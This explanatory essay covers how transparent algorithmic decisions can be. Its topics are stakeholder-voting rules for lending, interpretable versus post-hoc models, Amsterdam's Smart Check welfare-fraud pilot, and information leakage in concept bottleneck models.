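Rules that use only rankings are less sensitive to small errors. In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) propose giving each party its own language-model agent and combining the agents' ranked lists with established voting rules. One of these, the Borda count, would give an option two points for each party that ranks it first and one point for each that ranks it second. The florist's full loan wins by five points to four, and correcting her 0.55 to 0.51 does not change the result because her ranking stays the same. However, the Borda count does not measure how much each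 party gains or loses. The regulator loses 0.20 from the full loan, while the bank gains only 0.09. Forster and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that different voting rules give very different results. They have not yet evaluated their framework.

### Who chose the rule?

An operator can display every rule's recommendation and let the officer decide. If the operator wants a single rule, the framework tests the candidates on past cases, using metrics that the user selects, such as accuracy, profit or equal approval rates across groups. On each metric it rescales the results so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then multiplies the rescaled results by the user's weights and adds them up:

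S(D) = Σₕ wₕ × P(D, Mₕ)

Here D is a candidate rule, Mₕ is a metric, wₕ is its weight and P is the rescaled result. The pipeline applies the rule with the highest S(D) to new cases.

The rescaling has an awkward consequence. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the user compares only rules A and B, then adds a poor rule, C.

| Rule | Raw result, metric 1 | Raw result, metric 2 | S(D) with A and B only | S(D) with C added |
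|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.5 | – | 0.2 |

With two candidates, rule B is worse than rule A on the first metric and scores 0 on it. Rule C is far worse on that metric, so adding it raises B's rescaled result to 0.67 and B's total to 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. B now beats A, although neither rule's performance has changed and nobody would use C, since B beats it on both metrics.

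This could easily happen in practice, because Vineis and colleagues count simple baselines among their decision functions, such as always doing what is best for one party. Adding or removing a baseline that no one intends to use could change which compromise the bank adopts. To notice this, an auditor would need the full list of candidates, not just the winning rule and its score.

Fixed endpoints would solve the problem. If 0 and 1 on each metric meant the same thing regardless of which rules were compared, A would score 0.70 and B 0.60 with or without C. Someone would have to choose the endpoints for a metric such as profit, but they could do so openly and in advance.

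Selecting the rule by score also affects what the bank can honestly tell the florist. The bank uses maximin because it did best on the bank's chosen metrics. If those metrics were mostly about profit, an officer who says the bank chose it to protect whichever party would do worst has named the right rule but given an unfaithful explanation, however plausible it sounds.

The bank may have more influence than its column in the table suggests. In the lending framework, it is one of the three parties, and if it also runs the system, it chooses the metrics and weights used to select the rule. By contrast, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which models an AI system as a way of combining stakeholders' stated preferences, does not count the company that controls the system as a stakeholder.

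### How far back the trail goes

An officer with access to all of this can trace the €6,000 offer back to maximin, and from there to the two numbers that decided it, the florist's 0.55 and the regulator's 0.52. An auditor with the records of S(D) can see which metrics and weights favoured maximin. A single model that went straight from bank statements to "offer €6,000" would have no such steps to trace, and nobody could tell whether the regulator's interests had affected the offer at all.

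A decision can be traced only as far as the learned models, which are random forests in the lending experiment. A bank could replace the forests with interpretable models, but no choice of model would show where the reward models' training data came from.

### What the experiments tested

Vineis and colleagues tried the framework on two datasets. The lending dataset contained past loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. The healthcare dataset was derived from a randomised experiment on whether home visits improve infants' cognitive test scores. The parties in the healthcare case were a healthcare provider, a policy maker and a parent, and the only choice was whether to treat the child.

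Vineis and colleagues wrote a formula for each party's preferences instead of collecting preferences from real banks, applicants or parents. The bank's formula, for example, gave a higher reward when the borrower repaid in full. The researchers added random noise to imitate the variety of human opinion and trained the reward models on the results, so the models were learning to reproduce the researchers' own assumptions. They acknowledge this and say that modelling real preferences is outside the main scope of their work.

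Within those limits, the baselines generally made the most accurate lending decisions, while the compromise rules tended to approve different groups at more equal rates. However, accuracy here means agreement with an "Oracle" that assigns one correct action to each actual repayment outcome, which favors a baseline that simply acts on the predicted outcome.

In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers also made the parties more selfish. The bank valued a loan only if it expected full repayment, and the applicant wanted the loan whether or not she could repay it. This increased the conflict between performance and fairness and made the decisions more conservative. The experiment shows that the decisions depend heavily on the rewards, which makes it more of a problem that the rewards were invented.

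Replacing the random forest with a simpler predictor based on the most similar past cases reduced accuracy, but the fairness and profit measures changed by different amounts. A bank therefore can't judge the whole pipeline by its predictor's accuracy. None of these experiments involved loan officers or other users.

### Whose preferences do the numbers represent?

A column headed "Applicant" would look the same whether it contained the florist's own preferences, the average answer from a survey of borrowers, or a developer's guess. Even a reward model trained on real answers would assign the florist the preferences of people whose records resemble hers, most of whom may not need a van.

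The earlier version of the Vineis paper warns that rewards designed "on desk" may misrepresent disadvantaged people in particular, and recommends involving them directly or measuring how decisions affect them. Researchers can collect real preferences for at least some problems. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare pairs of outcomes for a whole transplant system, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list versus better survival after surgery. Participants answered about 40 questions each on average. The researchers combined the answers into one set of weights and used these to search for an allocation policy.

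They deliberately asked about results for the whole system, not which of two patients should get a heart. They think asking about individual patients confuses the ends that people care about with the means of achieving them. The lending framework is closer to the approach they reject, because its reward models score each action on each case.

Zilberstein and colleagues' method relies on the simplifying assumption that each person's preferences are a weighted sum, like the baker's balancing rule. They make this assumption because they prove that if preferences can take almost any shape, the information needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. They also gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, and none predicted the participants' choices more accurately than the weighted sums did, which is decent support for the assumption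 in their setting.

Zilberstein and colleagues calculate that current US heart allocation achieves 66% of the value that a planner with perfect hindsight could achieve, and that their policy achieves 95%. Both figures use the combined weights to measure value, so they are weak evidence of whether those weights represent everyone fairly. The weights come from participants' real preferences, but merging those preferences hides disagreement between participants. Vineis and colleagues keep the parties' numbers separate, but they invented the numbers.

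Many organisations will rely on staff to represent outsiders. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes three workshops at the lending platform Kiva, where employees were the main participants because they would decide what to change. Employees who designed the user interface typically represented the lenders' interests, and the engineers had little contact with outside parties. A bank that gets the applicant's rewards from its staff should label that column "Applicant, according to our staff", even though staff may well know their customers.

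Consulting people doesn't necessarily give them influence either. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, which found that the vast majority consulted communities on narrow details of implementation and did not give them real decision-making power. A bank that asked applicants for their rewards but chose the rule alone would be doing the same.

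*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for dividing a budget among projects, gives participants more control. Before the algorithm runs, they decide how much weight to give individual votes relative to their shared values. This would be harder to organise for lending, where applicants come and go, but a panel of past borrowers could choose between maximin and the product rule.

### Showing the trade-off before choosing

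Another option is to show people the available compromises before anyone settles on a formula. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis et al., 2026) models a decision-maker, the people affected and a "social planner" who cares about fairness between groups. It plots the policies where the decision-maker's result can't improve without making the planner's worse. The stakeholders then discuss the plot and choose a policy together.

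In the example with German credit data, how much utility the lender gives up for fairness depends heavily on how fairness is defined. If the planner considers only the welfare of the worst-off group, a policy with separate approval thresholds for each group can keep about 98% of the lender's maximum utility. If the planner wants no inequality between groups, the lender keeps less than 75%. A score such as S(D) would compress this difference into one number.

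In this framework, a readable formula calculates the planner's value from the groups' welfare, so the planner doesn't need a learned model of the regulator's preferences. But Gupta and colleagues still have to specify what a loan or a refusal is worth to applicants, and their results are sensitive to that choice. They also find that under the equality standard, policies that decide partly at random give better trade-offs than fixed thresholds. An applicant refused at random could receive a complete and faithful explanation of the procedure and still find no fact in it to correct.

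A plot doesn't determine which trade-off to choose. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a similar lending example, in which maximising the bank's utility leaves women worse off than men, and acknowledges that its framework has no principled way to set the right trade-off.

Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, in *DARE* (2026), object to fixing the criteria in advance. They argue that in many decisions people work out what they want along the way, as laws, priorities and values change, so explanations should show how the criteria developed. Their framework is conceptual, but the point applies to the florist's bank. If the bank changed its weights last month after a run of defaults, a screen showing only the current weights would leave out part of the reason for her offer. A dated record of who changed the weights, and why, would supply the missing part.

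## Is a readable model enough for a transparent decision?

A bank using the lending framework of Vineis and colleagues could replace its random forests with models that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped build the subscale credit model of Chen and colleagues, thinks lenders, hospitals and courts should prefer such models. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) is the best-known case for them.

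### Rudin's argument

Rudin begins by arguing that a post-hoc explanation can't match an opaque model on every case, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether their case is one of them.

She then denies that opaque models are more accurate on structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A short list of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. The rules predicted a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

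Rudin concludes that nobody should settle for an explanation that may be wrong if a readable model does the job equally well. She suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no opaque model should be used where an equally accurate readable one exists. A milder version would require sellers of opaque models to report how well a readable competitor performs. This is useful because a particular bank can learn very little from the claim that readable models are "often as accurate". Someone has to build the readable model and compare the two, and Rudin concedes that this can take more computing and expertise than training an opaque one.

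The philosopher Alex John London argues for putting accuracy ahead of interpretability in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they had good reason to, because they could see that it worked. London's argument is strong when an opaque model is more accurate than a readable one, but it gives no reason to prefer the opaque model when the two are equally accurate.

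### Point scores and additive models

A sparse point score is about as small as a useful model gets. It consists of a few yes-or-no facts, each worth a small whole number of points. Doctors have long added up such scores by hand. Algorithms can now choose the facts and the points from data, and "sparse" means that they keep the number of facts low. Suppose the baker's bank replaced its repayment predictor with this invented score:

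| Fact | Points | The baker, asking for €10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten or more overdrawn days in six months | 2 | 2 (nineteen days) |
| Two or more late payments | 1 | 1 |
| Income under €2,000 a month | 2 | 0 (€2,600) |
| Loan larger than three times monthly income | 1 | 1 (3.8 times) |
| **Total** | | **4** |

A fixed formula turns the total into a risk of not repaying in full:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − total))

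With 4 points, the baker's risk is 1 / (1 + 2.72), or 27%. A loan of €6,000 would be only 2.3 times her income, so her score would drop to 3 points and her risk to 1 / (1 + 7.39), or 12%. The bank's original predictor's estimates for the same two cases were 30% and 12%. The loan officer could do this calculation on paper in front of the baker.

The score is crude at its thresholds. If the baker cut her overdrawn days from nineteen to ten, her risk would stay at 27%, but one day fewer would take it to 5%. An additive model smooths this out by replacing each row of the table with a curve. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, give the general form:

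y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each x is a feature such as overdrawn days, and each f is that feature's curve. The officer reads the height of each curve at the baker's value for that feature and adds the heights to β₀. The bank then converts the sum to a risk between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped formula like the one above.

A sum of separate curves can't represent a rule that late payments matter only for customers who are also overdrawn. Seet and colleagues explain that the model needs extra terms for this, each depending on several features at once, and that the number of possible terms grows quickly. Fifteen features allow 105 pairs and 455 triples. A person can read a pair as a coloured grid, but most readers couldn't follow a few hundred triples. An explainable boosting machine, an additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees,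 usually adds only a limited number of pairs.

Reading the curves can reveal dangerous mistakes. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes an additive model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. A doctor who sees the asthma term can remove it, but only if she knows enough medicine to find it odd.

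### How faithful can a post-hoc explanation be?

Rudin shows that a simpler model used to explain an opaque one must misrepresent it in some cases. But the baker may only need an accurate explanation of her own case. If the bank reruns its opaque predictor without her nineteen overdrawn days and gets 85%, that result is both a post-hoc explanation and an exact report of how the model behaves.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution, an account of how much each part contributed to an output. The attribution must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes a part (agreement), and the change must be of a kind that the model's training prepared it for (validity).

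The 85% meets the first condition, because the bank made the change. Validity is less certain, because customers with two late payments and no overdrawn days may be rare, in which case the predictor had few similar examples to learn from. Madsen and colleagues argue that methods such as SHAP often have this problem because they replace inputs with stand-in values that never occurred in training. Seet and colleagues point out that software can calculate SHAP values exactly for tree-based models, including random forests, but only approximately for neural networks. An exact calculation can still use unrealistic stand-in values.

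Madsen and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but argue that ordinary training doesn't guarantee it. Their claim is weaker than Rudin's and probably closer to the truth. A point score has an advantage here, since removing the overdrawn days always removes exactly two points. But the bank would still need to check whether the new total predicts anything for such an unusual customer.

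### Accuracy on tables, and the choice between equal models

Seet and colleagues argue that readable models should do well on tabular data because reordering a table's columns loses no information, so there is no spatial or sequential pattern for a neural network to exploit. They say that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on such data, particularly when the dataset is small, but less so when the outcome depends on many features in combination. They take this from earlier research and don't test it.

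Rudin has a more general reason for optimism. Many datasets can be fitted by a great many models of nearly equal accuracy, which statisticians call a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it may well contain a model simple enough to read, so the search is worth attempting, though it may not succeed.

Equally accurate models can also support different reasons for the same decision. The point score and the original predictor give the baker nearly the same risk. Deleting her two late payments raises her predicted chance of full repayment from 73% to 88% under the point score, but only from 70% to 71% under the predictor. Even if the two models are equally accurate across all the bank's customers, "two late payments" is a sound reason under the point score and a misleading one under the predictor. Which model applies to her depends on a choice the bank made for convenience.

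Madsen and colleagues cite research in which models with almost identical accuracy gave the same feature opposite effects, and other work in which advice on how to get a better result from one model failed under another. A readable model lets the baker see which reasons it uses, but the bank would have to document separately why it chose that model.

Bell and colleagues (2022) question whether "readable" models are easier to understand. For *It's Just Not That Simple*, they compared models in two public policy settings, measuring accuracy and asking people to anticipate a model's output, pick out its most important feature and rate their own understanding. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which supports Rudin's position. But they also found that the supposedly interpretable models were no easier to understand than the opaque ones, which does not support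 her position. More information about a model may have confused people. Because the study tested understanding, it provides little evidence about whether an explanation is faithful or whether readable models improve decisions.

### Images, text and a readable language model

Rudin's claim about accuracy is hardest to defend for images and text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a curve showing its effect on the prediction is meaningless too. Seet and colleagues say that decision trees perform worse than neural networks on such data because each branch tests only one feature. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of stored examples. Other researchers make the network predict named concepts before its final prediction, which helps only if the learned concepts match their names.

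Madsen and colleagues, who work at Guide Labs, attempted something similar for text. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in blanks. A large neural network processes the text, and a final module then splits the result into three parts. One is a weighted sum of about 33,700 named concepts, another is a sum of roughly three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learned for itself, and the last is a remainder. For every candidate word y:

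score(y) = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

This is an additive model whose features come from a neural network. The explanation matches the model's calculation exactly at the last step, because that step is only a sum. It doesn't show how the network decided that a concept was present, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable. They report that concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the word scores in the base model, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. When they tried dropping the remainder, the model became noticeably less capable, so they kept it.

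Validity was harder to achieve. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in blanks, so blanking out a word produces a familiar kind of input and is a fair way to test what happens without that word. But the attribution method moves from the blank to the word in small steps, and the model was not trained on the blends in between.

Steering a model with named concepts also proved unreliable. After the main training run, Madsen and colleagues injected concepts into the model to steer its writing, but roughly a third never activated at any strength. They associated this problem with less frequent concepts and attributed it to the model not having been trained on injections. Steering improved after they added short phases of such training.

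In small-scale experiments, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the module reduced performance by a small, fixed amount across that range. Models with the module even improved slightly faster with scale, but they attribute this to the module burdening the smallest models. The module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and 4% of Steerling-8B.

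Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8% and the best of them reached 67.3%. The gap widened after further training to follow instructions, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6% and five rivals averaging 45.4%. Those rivals had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from making the model readable and how much from training it with less computing power. The gap is still large enough that a hospital choosing among today's models of this size would have to weigh it.

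### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a readable model on real people. The city screens applications for welfare benefits and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit applicants at home. In 2019 it began to design Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of them.

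The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code for Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, through a public records request. Its article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* confirms that the model was an explainable boosting machine with fifteen features. The city referred applicants who scored above 0.56 to investigators. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished article from the same investigation, lists past benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses among the features. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

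City staff then tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Among people with nothing to investigate, share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
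| Among flagged people, share flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose to equalise the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

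To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants' cases with real problems and more to their cases without problems, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap between the two groups nearly closed, but the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't tried to correct, widened on another measure.

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations had increased, while the chance that one would uncover a problem had barely changed.

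The city gives a more favorable account on its openresearch.amsterdam project page, where it says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. The claim of better performance is hard to check because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, leaving nothing to compare it with. Pulitzer Center, however, reports that a human reviewed the same applications.

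Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because, according to both accounts, the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The council later backed him. Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### What readability found and what it could not settle

Openness about the model did help before the pilot. The development team explained the variables to the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their representatives. The council objected to year of birth, among other things, and the team removed variables that might discriminate. Journalists later used the model to score an invented applicant. For these checks, the city had to disclose the model's inputs and give people access to the model. It could have done the same with a random forest.

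The city could not have found the bias against non-Dutch applicants from the fifteen curves alone, because nationality was not an input and so had no curve. The bias arose because the features had different typical values in different groups. The city found it by counting wrong flags in each group, a method that would also have worked on an opaque model. To do this, it needed data on nationality, and investigators had to recheck the cases.

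The readable formula didn't explain the pilot's reversal either. Lighthouse Reports had the code but still found it hard to identify what caused the model's decline. Chance may account for some of the swing, because each group contained few applications after the city divided them.

A miscalibrated threshold probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the wider population. Suppose the true rates of investigation-worthy cases were 50% and 7%, and the two populations were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. Adjusting for the lower rate multiplies the odds by 7/93, which gives 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. An investigator who understood the formula perfectly would still take 0.56 to mean "more likely than not" unless she knew where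 the training cases came from.

The target was also questionable. Smart Check predicted whether an investigator would consider a case worth pursuing, and the city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones had this label. The model would learn the same curves whether that difference came from real errors in applications or from whom investigators distrusted.

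Some objections would have applied even to a perfectly accurate model. The Participation Council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3% and thought it disproportionate to process everyone's data to find them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that the city hadn't shown the algorithm to be necessary or useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. A clearer formula would not have answered him, but the city could have done so with evidence about benefits and harms or with a political decision.

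Even the public description of the model is out of date. *Researchworthiness*, the official Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, lists the model as "out of use". Yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and as judging applications better than a staff member. Residents can learn from it which kinds of data the model used, but not how the pilot turned out.

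## Do the intermediate steps mean what their labels say?

The inputs to Amsterdam's model came with names, but the pixels of a knee x-ray don't, so something has to turn them into findings before anyone can read a reason from them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made a neural network do this as its first step. An encoder, g, maps the image x to a list of values c for named concepts such as "bone spurs" and "joint space narrowing". A predictor, f, then maps the list to the answer y, which here is the severity of arthritis:

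c = g(x) and y = f(c), so y = f(g(x))

The concept list is the intermediate output of this two-module pipeline. The predictor never receives the x-ray, so it can use only the information in the list. Later research found that the list can also carry information that its labels don't describe.

Engineers can convert almost any network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty when the units' outputs differ from the concept labels. People have to label the concepts in the training images, but not in new ones.

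### Three ways to train the two modules

In independent training, f learns from the radiologists' own findings, while g separately learns to predict those findings from the x-ray. In sequential training, g comes first and f then learns from g's predictions, including the mistakes. Joint training adjusts both modules at once to minimise

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

The number λ sets how much the concept labels count. At zero, the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer has no particular meaning.

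Koh and colleagues tested all three schemes on 36,369 knee x-rays labelled for ten findings, and on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, labelled for 112 attributes.

| Training | Average error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

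The arthritis figure is a root mean square error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. Using the concept list did not make predictions from the x-rays worse. It reduced accuracy somewhat on the birds, and joint training recovered more than half of the lost accuracy by letting the concepts shift towards whatever helped to identify the species.

The list also lets a user correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can override that value and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing some of the model's wrong concept values with the correct ones from the dataset, and accuracy rose well above that of the ordinary network. An override changes a value inside the model, and its effect on the grade doesn't show what causes the patient's disease. If swelling is a good predictor of arthritis, correcting "swelling"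 can make the grade more accurate even though reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

Overriding a concept changes the answer only if the model uses that concept to compute it. Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict both the attributes and the species without using the attributes to predict the species, and it misidentified only 16.2% of the birds. It could display the same list of attributes as a concept bottleneck model, but changing an entry would not change the predicted species.

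### One label, two diagnoses

In a hypothetical hospital system, the encoder gives "lesion present" a value between 0 and 1. The screen shows "lesion present" whenever the value is above 0.5. The predictor multiplies the value by 40 and diagnoses a disease if the result is over 38.

| | Value inside the system | Screen | Score | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.90 | Lesion present | 36 | No disease |
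| Second patient | 0.99 | Lesion present | 39.6 | Disease |

The displayed concept is the same for both patients, so it can't explain the difference. The second patient's lesion may be clearer. The encoder could also have learned to raise the value slightly for scans from a specialist clinic, whose patients are more likely to have the disease. That would improve the diagnoses and barely affect the concept error, because the value stays on the correct side of 0.5. Showing the decimals wouldn't help much, since a doctor would probably read 0.99 as greater certainty about the lesion.

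This is called leakage, meaning that an intermediate output carries information beyond what its label describes. Leakage also makes overrides unpredictable. In many of these models, a concept value of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite number inside the network, so researchers usually enter the 95th percentile of the unit's values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Suppose the 95th percentile is 0.98, and a doctor looks at the first scan, agrees that there is a lesion and enters "present". Her entry raises the score from 36 to 39.2 and changes the diagnosis to "disease", even though she only confirmed a lesion that the system had already reported.

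Ragkousis and Parbhoo define the amount of leakage in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024):

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is uncertainty about the answer, c is the yes-or-no concept and ĉ is the system's internal value for it. Suppose half of the patients with a lesion have the disease. Knowing only that a patient has a lesion leaves one bit of uncertainty, as much as a coin toss. If the internal value splits these patients into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance of disease and the other with a 10% chance, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so 0.53 bits have leaked. The measure counts any extra information about the answer as leakage, whether it is the size of the lesion or the name of the clinic.

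The clearest demonstration comes from *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), which describes artificial datasets whose concepts, by design, reveal nothing about the answer. Models that passed on their concept predictions as values between 0 and 1 were still highly accurate. When the researchers rounded those values to 0 or 1 first, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected for concepts that carry no information about the answer.

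How much extra information leaks through the concept values depends partly on the training scheme. In joint training, the encoder is adjusted to reduce diagnostic errors, so it can learn to add information to the concept values that helps the diagnosis. In sequential training, diagnostic errors don't affect the encoder, but the predictor learns from the encoder's fractional concept values and can exploit any pattern in them. In independent training, the predictor learns only from true concept labels. Consistent with this, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) found that independent training came closest to the intended behaviour. However, the concepts often did not correspond to meaningful parts of the image under any of the schemes when the study traced which pixels influenced them.

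Rounding would give both patients a score of 40 and the same diagnosis. It would also discard any real uncertainty about the lesion and may not stop leakage completely. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, warn that leakage may persist whatever form the concept values take. Ten yes-or-no concepts allow 1,024 combinations, and a jointly trained encoder could use some of the rarer ones as a code. The encoder would then have to get some labels wrong, and a careful check could at least detect those errors.

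### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards each unit for containing enough information to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, the "lesion" unit could encode the entire scan and still satisfy the objective.

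Their alternative, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty meant to make the unit's value predictable from the concept label. For a yes-or-no concept, training pulls the unit towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The two patients' lesion units would therefore have similar values, unless something else in training kept them apart.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues omitted some known attributes from the concept list and trained a second network to predict them from the model's internal values. They report how much of the uncertainty about an omitted attribute those values remove, beyond what can be learned from the listed concepts. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with the minimal version at its strictest setting.

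| Images | Hidden information recovered: ordinary | Hidden information recovered: minimal | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (computer-drawn scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

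In the first row, the task was to name an object's shape. The ordinary model was right every time, even though the listed concepts were poor predictors of shape. Removing the unlisted information lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points. A user reading the ordinary model's concept list would have seen almost nothing that explained its answers. The model also retained information about the scene's orientation, which has no bearing on shape.

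The penalty was much less effective on photographs, removing only about a twentieth of the hidden information on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot. Medical scans are probably closer to photographs than to drawn shapes in how much they vary.

They also simulated overrides, in which a model's concepts are corrected. Correcting many concepts in an ordinary model sometimes increased its errors. Minimal models with a low or medium penalty generally gained the most from corrections. Overrides worked about equally well in all the models on a dataset of animal photographs, where every model leaked little.

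### Do penalties clean up the concepts?

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) add a different penalty, on the information that the concept layer as a whole carries about the image. The rest of the objective rewards information about the answer. They tested two versions of the penalty on six kinds of concept model.

For a jointly trained model on the bird photographs, one version raised accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7% and lowered the oracle impurity score from 4.69 to 2.01. This score measures how much each concept's value reveals about the other concepts beyond what their true labels would, so lower is better. A second score, for impurity spread across the whole set of concepts, fell only from 66.3 to 62.3. In simulated overrides, accuracy rose steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts, whereas the ordinary jointly trained model's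 accuracy dipped partway through.

Removing the most predictive half of the concepts had a larger effect than the penalty. The ordinary model's oracle impurity score rose to 16.29, and the penalised model's to 13.26. On this measure, a penalised model with half the concepts therefore leaked far more than an unpenalised model with all of them. A hospital that wanted less leakage might do better to pay radiologists to label more concepts than to adjust the training.

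Galliamov and colleagues' results are less uniform than their claim that the penalties consistently improve on the originals. On the animal photographs, for example, one penalty lowered the accuracy of an independently trained model with rounded concepts from 83.6% to 82.3%. It is also unclear how the penalties work. By the researchers' estimates, the plain concept bottleneck models discarded more information about the image than the penalised ones did. In two more elaborate models, the penalised versions discarded more, as expected. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that plain models discard useful and useless information alike. That may be true, but it means the drop in leakage scores isn't good evidence that the bottleneck became narrower.

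Cleaner concepts lowered accuracy for Almudévar and colleagues but raised it somewhat for Galliamov and colleagues. Differences in the concept lists probably explain much of this. Almudévar and colleagues deliberately left out attributes that helped to predict the answer, so a model without leakage could not use them. The accuracy gains in the other experiments came from fuller lists.

### The case for letting some information through

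In practice, concept lists are usually incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody knows in advance every finding that will matter. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that designers should therefore control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

The main experiment used only 22 of the bird dataset's 112 concepts. A strict model had only those 22 and used independent training. A hybrid model had the same 22 plus 500 unlabeled units, and its training included an extra penalty for wrong answers when all the named concepts were correct. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds and the strict model 47.6%, though they were almost equally good at detecting the named concepts.

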